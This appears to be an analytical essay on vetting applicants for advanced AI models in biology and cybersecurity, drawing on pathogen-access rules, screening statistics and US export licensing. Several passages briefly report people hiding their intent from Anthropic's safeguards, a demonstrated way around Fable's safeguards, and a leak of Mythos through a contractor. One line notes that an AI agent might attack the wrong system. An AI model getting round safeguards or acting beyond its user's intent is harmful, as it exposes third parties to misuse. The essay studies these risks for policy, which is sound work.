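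Anthropic's biology program has since begun taking applications. As of early December, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that life-science researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through the program, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists it beside the cyber program. The Mythos announcement does not specify what evidence a laboratory should provide. A biology lab has much less guidance before it applies than a penetration-testing firm, which can compare itself with Anthropic's published list.

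The two programs also have different rules for storing data. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of Mythos users for 30 days by default. It exempts some cyber customers but mentions no exemption for life scientists. A drug company may therefore hesitate to send the model the structure of an unpatented compound. The planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leave the data with the customer, could resolve that concern.

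### What unapproved biologists get

A biologist without approval can still use Anthropic's public models. When Claude Fable 5 came out, its filters blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then loosened the filters, but said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

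Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's filters intervened 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions than the original filters did. As Buntz pointed out, that is a relative figure, and Anthropic did not publish how often the filters still made mistakes. The improvement mostly helps students and patients, because professional requests in the restricted fields still went to Opus.

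Anthropic's test results give some idea of what these professionals lose. On a benchmark of research tasks from many sciences, Anthropic reported 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 58.7% for Opus 5.5. The filters barely affected Fable's score, probably because few tasks were in restricted areas. A virologist whose requests all went to Opus would get performance closer to Opus's 58.7%.

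The gap was much smaller on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Opus would be nearly as useful for that task if its filters allowed the work, so Anthropic could help many protein designers by relaxing those filters instead of giving them Mythos.

### Are there good reasons to vet institutions?

Institutions already supervise dangerous research, which is one argument for vetting them. In the United States, an institution that receives federal health-research funding for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee review that work. An AI company can't inspect a laboratory's freezers or interview its technicians, so it makes sense to rely on people who can.

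But such committees review experiments, and a model may help with a design long before anyone proposes an experiment. A scientist could also use the model for something unrelated to the approved project. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work from Anthropic's safeguards. One case reportedly involved a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus. These cases show that an institutional connection is not enough to show that a request is safe, although they don't prove that the researchers wanted a weapon.

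The case also helps explain why OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to an approved organisation's own staff and forbids the organisation from offering it to outsiders through another product. When requests pass through an intermediary, the AI company may not know which institution they come from.

A stronger argument for requiring applicants to belong to an institution is the harm that a mistaken approval could do. In 2025 Anthropic argued that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits were making materials easier to obtain, while AI was making expertise easier to obtain. It has since judged that Fable 5.1 could make it easier for someone with only basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The requirement keeps most such people out, because few of them work in a laboratory that could pass the review. It also excludes some legitimate independent scientists,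 so whether it is justified depends on how the harm of refusing them compares with the harm of approving someone dangerous.

Outsiders have few ways to check how large the risk is. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as the model acting autonomously, but had disclosed no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review recommended one, partly because Anthropic's own conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence.

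The companies may also favour institutions because biologists lack a credential like a bug bounty record. A security researcher can point to a flaw they found, reported privately and helped to fix, which is evidence of both skill and restraint. Reviewers can easily check a biologist's papers, grants and patents, but these show competence more than restraint, and a skilled person with bad intentions is the applicant reviewers should fear most. Many scientists in industry also publish little. Vetting an applicant's employer only partly makes up for the missing credential, which is a reason to look for better evidence about individuals.

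### How the United States clears people to handle pathogens

Institutional checks are weakest against a trusted employee. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died in 2008, before any trial. An AI company reviewing his employer would have found a genuine institution with an obvious need for access.

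The US select agent program checks individuals as well as institutions. It controls pathogens and toxins that the government considers severe threats, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. Under the federal regulations as they stood in 2025, the process for a scientist has five steps:

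1. The institution registers with the program and appoints a responsible official.
2. The official names each person who needs access, and the program gives that person an identifying number.
3. The person sends the FBI a completed form and fingerprints.
4. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment, searching criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records for grounds that the law says disqualify someone.
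5. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture uses the result to grant or deny access. Approval lasts for up to three years, after which the person needs a new assessment.

The grounds for disqualification include unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism are barred unless they are permanent US residents. The government can also refuse someone whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power.

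For the most dangerous agents, the institution must also judge whether a person is suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. A colleague might notice a grievance that is too recent to show up in a search of records.

Under the regulations, someone who is denied access can appeal in writing within 180 days, giving the facts that support the appeal. The department responsible for the decision then reviews it and issues a final ruling. The regulations also allow a faster assessment for good cause, such as a public health emergency. In its published biology terms, OpenAI promises neither an appeal nor a faster assessment. It tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the notice they received or contact support.

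The AI access programs could adopt a named list of users without involving the FBI. OpenAI already requires organisations to limit GPT-Rosalind to approved users, but its published steps do not describe a background check on each scientist, and it relies on the institution for that. Companies cannot search government records themselves, although Anthropic's partnership with the US government might make a check against those records possible.

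An existing security risk assessment would also be useful evidence in an application. It could not be a general requirement, because scientists can get one only through an institution registered to hold the listed agents. OpenAI considers GPT-Rosalind best suited to computational biologists and others in the early stages of research, many of whom never handle a pathogen. The assessment's list of disqualifying grounds gives applicants a clear rule, but it also bars some harmless people because of their nationality or an old conviction, which limits its use as a model for AI access.

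### Access to biological design tools

The problem extends beyond general-purpose models to biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. Scientists use them to design new molecules. University groups build many of these tools and release them for anyone to download. A small research group has no department to review applications, and once its model is public, it can't withdraw access from someone who misuses it.

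Proposals for managed access would put some control in place before a tool is released. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has argued for matching the controls on each tool to its risk, so that most tools stay easy to obtain and scientists don't have to apply to use low-risk ones. This would require somebody to assess each tool before its developers publish it.

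A working example comes from research on DNA screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used generative design tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer. Some of the new versions passed the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and the researchers worked with suppliers to improve it. Publishing everything would have given others a way to look for the remaining gaps, so the team placed its sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit based in Switzerland.

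Researchers who want this material give their identity, affiliation and intended use. Biosecurity experts review the request, and approved users sign an agreement that restricts what they can share. The arrangement sorts the material by hazard and allows its release if the danger passes. One specialist body reviews requests on the scientists' behalf, which solves the staffing problem, and other small groups could use the same service. The arrangement has so far handled data and code from a single study, so it offers little evidence about how the process would cope with thousands of applications to use a popular model.

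Another proposal would restrict the training data. In *Science* in February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed graded access to biological data. Most data would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use the small share that could enable a model to design more dangerous pathogens. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had already excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model it released openly in 2025.

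Controlling dangerous training data could work even for models that anyone can download, because a model trained without it starts out less able to help someone cause harm. This does little about data that is already public, since a determined developer can collect it and train the model further. Applications would also start earlier, because vaccine researchers would need permission to train a model as well as to use one.

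## How should wrongful approvals be weighed against wrongful refusals?

Without better evidence, reviewers can make fewer wrongful approvals only by making more wrongful refusals. How strict they should be depends on how many applicants intend harm, how well reviewers detect them, how much damage one such applicant could do, and how much good an honest user would do.

### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them intend to misuse the model. Reviewers refuse 90% of those 20 and 5% of the honest applicants. These figures are invented.

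| | Misusers | Honest applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Approved | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

About 96.5% of the people refused are honest, even though the reviewers approved 95% of honest applicants. Honest applicants outnumber misusers by 499 to 1, so wrongly refusing 5% of them produces far more refusals than catching most of the misusers does. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, and a company that treated everyone it refused as a suspect would be wrong about 28 times as often as it was right.

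The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for US government employees, contains a similar calculation. It assumed that 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, and that a test would catch 16 of them but wrongly flag about 1,600 of the others. The example is also hypothetical and assumes a more accurate test than the council expected in practice. The invented reviewers above make fewer errors of both kinds, which is probably optimistic.

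In a statement also titled *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the committee's chair, Stephen Fienberg (2002), described the effect of moving the pass mark. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a test strict enough to catch eight of them fails about 1,600 people. If the agency relaxes the test until only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches only two of the spies. Reducing both errors requires a more accurate test.

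### When to refuse

Let p be the probability that an applicant will misuse the model, B the value of giving access to an honest user, and H the harm a misuser would do. B includes the benefit to everyone the user protects. Approving an applicant brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH, while refusing brings neither. The company should therefore refuse when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

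p > B / (B + H)

If a misuser does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest user does good, the threshold for refusing an applicant is about a 0.1% chance of being a misuser. The average applicant in the example has a 0.2% chance before the review, so a company that couldn't review applications should refuse everyone. Among applicants who pass the review, the chance is 0.021%, and the company should admit them. The program in this example is therefore worth running only if the company reviews applications.

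If a misuser does 10,000 times as much harm as an honest user does good, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the rate of misusers is above that even among the people who passed. The two approved misusers would do 20,000B of harm, against 9,481B of benefit from the honest users. The company could bring the harm below the benefit by catching 96% of misusers instead of 90%, without refusing any more honest people, or by monitoring users closely enough to prevent a little over half of the harm.

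A stricter pass mark might also work. If refusing 20% of honest applicants raised the detection rate to 98%, the program would again do more good than harm, but 1,996 honest people would go without access.

With the original review, admitting the people who pass makes sense as long as H is below about 4,740B. If H is below about 28B, the company should admit even the people its reviewers would have refused, so the review serves no purpose.

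B also varies between applicants. A volunteer who maintains code on millions of devices may do ten times as much good with the model as the average user, which makes that volunteer's threshold about ten times higher. If H is 10,000 times the average benefit, a 0.021% chance of misuse is low enough to approve the volunteer but not an average applicant. A reviewer who looks only for signs of danger will miss this difference.

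### Cybersecurity and biology

The ratios of 1,000 and 10,000 are illustrations, because nobody has measured H or B for either field. The ratio is probably higher for the most dangerous biology, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. After a ransomware attack, a company can often restore its systems from backups, and the software maker can repair the flaw that let the attackers in, though an attack on a hospital can cost lives.

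Monitoring probably also reduces harm less in biology than in cybersecurity. A provider that finds a malicious exploit in its records can warn the maker of the software. If it finds that it has helped someone design a pathogen, it can close the account and contact the authorities, but the rest of the work happens in a laboratory that the provider cannot see.

These differences favour a fairly open cyber program with strong monitoring, and a narrower biology program that requires better evidence from each applicant. They also give some support to the rule that biologists must belong to an institution, if institutional scientists are less likely to misuse a model. But the threshold should depend more on the capability than on the field, because helping someone attack a power grid could do far more damage than helping a drug company plan routine experiments.

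An applicant who doesn't qualify for full access may qualify for a restricted tier. Suppose H is 10,000B at full access, and the restricted tier removes 90% of the harm a misuser could do but only half of the benefit to an honest user. The ratio of harm to benefit falls from 10,000 to 2,000, the threshold rises to about 0.05%, and the people who passed the review qualify.

Products that give customers only a finished result, such as a patch, go further in this direction. One is Anthropic's Claude Security, which has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code since August 2026. Anthropic gives no figure for how much risk this approach removes.

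### What the calculation leaves out

The number of misusers among the applicants matters a great deal, and a company cannot know it. The table changes only this number and keeps the reviewers' error rates the same. The last column shows the level of harm above which the company should refuse even applicants who pass review.

| Misusers among 10,000 applicants | Misusers approved, on average | Honest applicants approved | Highest acceptable H |
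|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 9,498 | about 47,000B |
| 20 | 2 | 9,481 | about 4,700B |
| 200 | 20 | 9,310 | about 470B |

Two companies with identical reviewers could reach opposite conclusions because one guesses that 2 applicants are misusers and the other guesses 200. The National Research Council found that this base rate affected the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than the test's accuracy or pass mark did. It also noted that nobody ever knows the true base rate in screening, though one can set rough limits on it.

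A refused misuser can also read the published criteria, collect suitable paperwork and try again. Anthropic allows a new application seven days after a refusal. Suppose that everyone refused in the example reapplies once and the reviewers make errors at the same rates. They would approve another 474 honest people and, on average, 1.8 misusers. If H is 1,000B, this second round does more harm than good, because misusers make up a much larger share of the people reapplying than of the original applicants. A second review, whether through reapplication or appeal, therefore needs better evidence than the first. The actual outcome may be worse than this calculation, because honest people without credentials will still lack them a week later and misusers may return with better forgeries.

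Some would-be misusers never apply, because they don't want to show a passport. A review can therefore prevent harm without catching anyone, so the number of misusers it refuses understates its value. It can also put off honest people, who aren't counted among the refusals either. Fienberg's committee thought that lie-detector tests might deter some spies, but only while people believed that the tests worked. It also warned that too much faith in a screening test could lead an agency to neglect its other security measures. An AI company would make the same mistake if it monitored users less closely because they had passed a careful review.

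H should count only the additional harm that approval makes possible, which is small if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and an executive at the security company Corridor, had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable. He told reporters that he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). His comments concerned the public model with its safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about a Mythos model with its safeguards relaxed.

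An honest applicant can use another model too, which lowers B. But a hospital may forbid its staff to send data to an unapproved foreign service, while a criminal has no such rule to follow. As similar models spread, H therefore probably falls by more than B, which weakens the case for refusing people and could make a justified refusal a mistake within months.

Honest users can also cause harm. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, where a model acts in ways its user did not intend. For example, an honest tester's AI agent might attack the wrong system. Screening for bad intent cannot prevent this, so OpenAI advises customers to isolate such work from sensitive systems and encourages them to turn on automatic checks of an agent's riskier actions. The calculation should reduce B by the expected harm from accidents for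 every approved user.

### How well identity checks work

Government tests provide some real error rates, but only for confirming identity. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that check whether an identity document is genuine. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system met the target for wrongly accepting documents and a different one met the target for wrongly rejecting them, so none met both.

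Systems that match a selfie to the photo on a document did better. Ten of 16 met the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Researchers from the US General Services Administration and other organisations tested five vendors' systems on nearly 4,000 volunteers. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that two systems worked equally well across demographic groups and two worked poorly for at least one group. The fifth wrongly rejected 53.1% of genuine users. At that rate, about 5,300 of the honest applicants in the example would fail before anyone read about their work.

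The results of the document test and the 2024 study show that a company's choice of vendor can change its rate of wrongful refusals more than any decision its reviewers make. They can't be used to predict how well Persona, which checks businesses for OpenAI, would perform, because the vendors were anonymous in the document test and had code names in the 2024 study.

### Real people with borrowed identities

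Even a perfect identity check fails if the real person is cooperating with an impostor. In October 2026 a US defence contractor with a top secret clearance pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He had let other people use his identity and clearance to apply for remote jobs, in a scheme that sent money to North Korea. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reported at least 88 applications and nine job offers between June and October 2025. The contractor said he had not known of the North Korean connection.

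One offer was for work on a generative AI project for the US military. The employer noticed on a video call that the impostor did not match the contractor's age or appearance, and dismissed him before he did any work on the military contract. The longest job lasted about three weeks. The case doesn't show how often employers detect such fraud, because companies reject applicants for many other reasons.

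This fraud might be harder for an access program to catch than it was for an employer. The contractor could have shown his own passport, taken the selfie himself and described a genuine career, then let someone else use the account. Requiring a hardware key might not have stopped him either. He received employers' laptops at his home and let his partners control them from abroad, and he could have kept a key there too. Detecting this kind of fraud requires checks that continue after approval.

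### Access without an application

Some unauthorised users never apply. In April a small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

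No reviewer had approved the group, so this was not a wrongful approval. It is still a drawback of making the model available, and stricter application forms would not have prevented it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 companies in the program, and that each addition made a leak more likely.

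An organisation's probability of misuse therefore covers everyone who can reach the model through it, including thieves. Extra users are worth the risk only if they will do enough useful work with the model. Anthropic's October rules for its cyber program partly reflect this. They limit each organisation to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, but set no default limit for Defense Access.

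### The Daybreak Blue fault

In August 2026 OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. OpenAI apologised on its help page, calling the fault "our error". It emailed some affected users and asked them to verify again under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access without warning after having it for more than a month. Support staff confirmed a technical fault, which they said affected a limited number of users, and told the user to reapply. The user failed the new eligibility check, and support could not change the result. Two other people in the thread reported similar problems.

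OpenAI has not explained whether the fault led it to approve people who didn't qualify. If it did, removing them corrected a mistake, but the approvals weren't necessarily wrongful, because someone can fail an eligibility rule without intending harm. If the users did qualify, removing them was a wrongful refusal. Losing access can harm a defender more than never having had it, because work already under way may depend on the model.

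### No published error rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an approval, refusal or misuse rate in the rules and announcements for its cyber program. Anthropic wrote in its July guidance, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", but it did not estimate how often. OpenAI warns that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In April it gave approximate membership figures but not the number of applications, so readers cannot work out how selective the program is.

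Publishing approval and refusal rates would not reveal how many decisions were wrong. A company may discover a wrongful approval when an approved user attacks someone, but it rarely discovers a wrongful refusal, because it never sees what the refused applicant would have done with the model. Reviewers who hear only about their wrongful approvals have a reason to become stricter each year, even if they are already refusing too many people.

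A company could estimate wrongful refusals by giving a random sample of refused applications to experienced reviewers who don't know the original decision, and counting how many they would approve. It could estimate wrongful approvals by hiring people to apply under false pretences and counting how many get access.

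## What can export licensing teach access programs?

AI companies can learn from the US export licensing procedure, although the government has a poor record of following it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign buyers may receive dual-use products. It has published deadlines, warns applicants before it refuses them, and has reported its approval and denial rates, which the AI companies leave out of their cyber rules. But many exporters now report waits of six months or more. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary also used export law, without any of the usual steps, to issue an order that took two AI models offline within hours.

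### Ninety days from filing to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, to a vaccine maker abroad. A weapons program could use the same tank, so the sale may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, a chapter of the Export Administration Regulations, sets the deadlines. This section gives them in calendar days, based on the text as of March 1, 2026.

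Within nine days of registering an application in its electronic system, the bureau must ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. An interagency group called the Shield, which the State Department chairs, discusses products that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

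| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau does its first review and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments make their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department objects, and a more senior committee votes | 5 + 11 | 69 |
| A department objects again, and a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary votes | 5 + 11 | 85 |
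| The head of a dissenting department can appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, the overall limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. If a department misses its 30-day deadline, the bureau treats it as having no objection.

The applicant may wait longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, during some checks on the foreign buyer, and while other governments give assurances.

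Few disagreements over export license applications reach the higher levels of review. In fiscal 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security processed 37,943 applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 went to the next committee.

Officials in some departments also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had at times recommended denial because a formal dispute gave them more information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the bureau kept its reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, and that Energy Department reviewers did not always know a report existed. Anthropic could face the same problem when it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, unless both sides work from one file.

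### A warning before denial

If the bureau decides to deny an application, it must write to the applicant within five days. The notice gives the legal basis, the specific reasons (as far as national security allows), any changes that might lead the bureau to reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The fermenter company, for example, might offer a smaller tank or send better evidence about the buyer. The denial becomes final unless the bureau announces a different decision by the 45th day after the notice.

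The company then has another 45 days to appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, as of August 10, 2026, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, which also made the original decision. The company can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The denial normally stays in force during the appeal. The Under Secretary must give a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time", and that decision is final. Every other stage of the process has a limit in days.

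Courts offer exporters little further help, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. An exporter can still argue that the bureau violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but not merely that its decision was unreasonable. If a case reaches court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

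### How long applications really take

In fiscal 2023 the bureau approved 85% of applications, denied 2% and returned 13% without action. It can return an application if the sale needs no licence or the applicant hasn't supplied enough information. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the approval rate depends on whether these returns are counted. Excluding them raises it to 98%. Exporters may not apply for sales they expect the bureau to refuse, so the low denial rate doesn't prove that reviewers are lenient.

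Licensing decisions took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gave averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when the bureau processed only about 30,500 applications. The bureau noted that 62 days was well within the limit and that a government shutdown had slowed reviews for 43 days. Its account of the year's licensing didn't include approval or denial rates.

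Exporters describe a much slower system. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported a survey of 31 companies in early 2026. Of those that answered a question about average review time, 56% said it was more than 180 days, and only 22% said it was within the legal limit. Most respondents were large semiconductor companies, and trade associations distributed the survey, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. In August 2026, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* described applications pending for one to two years.

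The official average is easier to reconcile with the surveys if it covers only finished applications, because applications that the bureau never decides would then not raise the average. An AI company that published only its average approval time could hide its longest waits in the same way.

The British government publishes more useful figures. Its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reported that, of the standard individual applications closed in the government's newer computer system between January and March, 66% took no more than 20 working days and 92% took no more than 60. These figures also leave out unfinished cases, but they show what share of completed reviews were slow.

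A deadline is of limited use without enough staff to meet it. GAO found that the bureau's licensing arm had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. The bureau had no long-term staffing plan, and it was already missing some deadlines in 2023. For example, it is supposed to answer within 14 days when a company asks for an official ruling on how the regulations classify its product, but that year it took 201 days on average.

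Senior officials can also delay applications. In a July letter to Commerce officials, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, was holding up applications while he reviewed the documents (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to bureau officials just to find out the status of an application. A large chipmaker can afford that more easily than a small company.

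### Sales that need no application

Most American exports need no licence. Some controlled products can be exported under a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. In fiscal 2023 companies exported $18.2 billion of goods under exceptions and $8.5 billion under licences. An exporter using an exception must decide for itself whether the sale meets the conditions, and faces penalties if it is wrong.

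The bureau can also approve a buyer in advance. Under its Validated End-User program, it reviewed a buyer's compliance plans and customers once. American companies could then send specified products to the buyer's approved sites in China or India without a licence for each shipment. At the end of fiscal 2023 the program had 11 approved buyers in China and one in India. In September 2025 the bureau published a rule revoking the Chinese approvals and described this as closing a loophole.

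AI access programs resemble this system more than ordinary licensing, because they approve a user and then allow many requests. That saves time, but one decision can stop all of a user's work.

### The dispute over intrusion software

The closest precedent for gated cyber models is a set of export controls on hacking tools. In December 2013 the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates its members' export controls, agreed to restrict products connected with "intrusion software". They were responding to companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it,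 but not the software itself.

An exploit that a researcher writes to prove a flaw is real can fit that definition, so explaining how to build one could count as exporting the technology. In May 2015 the bureau proposed an American version of the controls, which would have required companies to get a licence to send these products to any country except Canada. The bureau planned to refuse most applications for tools that exploited unknown flaws.

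Security researchers objected that details of a flaw often have to be sent abroad to reach the person who can fix it. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, and that nobody should need one to report a bug. The bureau received nearly 300 comments and never put the proposal into force. Some other countries, including Japan, had already adopted the controls. In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version was difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them.

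The Wassenaar members amended the text in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged for responding to cyber incidents or for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, and put it into force in March 2022.

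The exception lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a license. It excludes a few heavily sanctioned countries and restricts sales to the governments of a larger group of countries, including China and Russia. Exporters can still send items to private recipients in China for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Microsoft objected that companies would have to find out whether each foreign researcher they worked with was acting for a government, but the bureau kept the restriction.

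The bureau took almost seven years to get from its first proposal to a working rule. Defenders would have been worse off if it had enforced the first version, because the definition was flawed and faster licensing would not have fixed that.

### Deemed exports and the order of June 2026

US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national, even in a conversation inside the United States, as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. Companies told CSIS that licences for deemed exports were especially slow.

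On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended this idea to the use of an AI model. He told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

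Lutnick did not explain in the letter why he thought the order was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. He said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the technique gave users a working cyber weapon.

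Anthropic disputed this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Stamos reached a similar conclusion from Amazon's analysis. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

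Commentators first had to guess at the directive's legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also suggests such a letter and links it to the department's powers over weapons of mass destruction.

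The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, showed that Lutnick had relied on two other provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also described. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require licences for exports that could serve foreign military intelligence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that neither the military-intelligence rule nor the deemed-export rule fit the order well. The first covers users from listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign national, including the British. More fundamentally, a deemed export requires the company to release technology, and a person who types a question into Claude never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The bureau itself had explained in 2016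 that potential access to technology was not a release.

The government could reply that a foreign competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The essay responds that people can also work out a program's source code from the finished software, yet the regulations do not treat sharing finished software with a foreign national as a deemed export.

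Rozenshtein found the government's case more plausible for some of the model's answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop controlled products, which could include hacking tools. That would support restricting dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 also challenged the idea that using a model counts as an export.

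Other critics questioned the motive for the order. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models, and that some observers saw the order as further punishment. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's publicity, which had presented the model as dangerous. In July, Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

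The restrictions ended in two stages. In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement but kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

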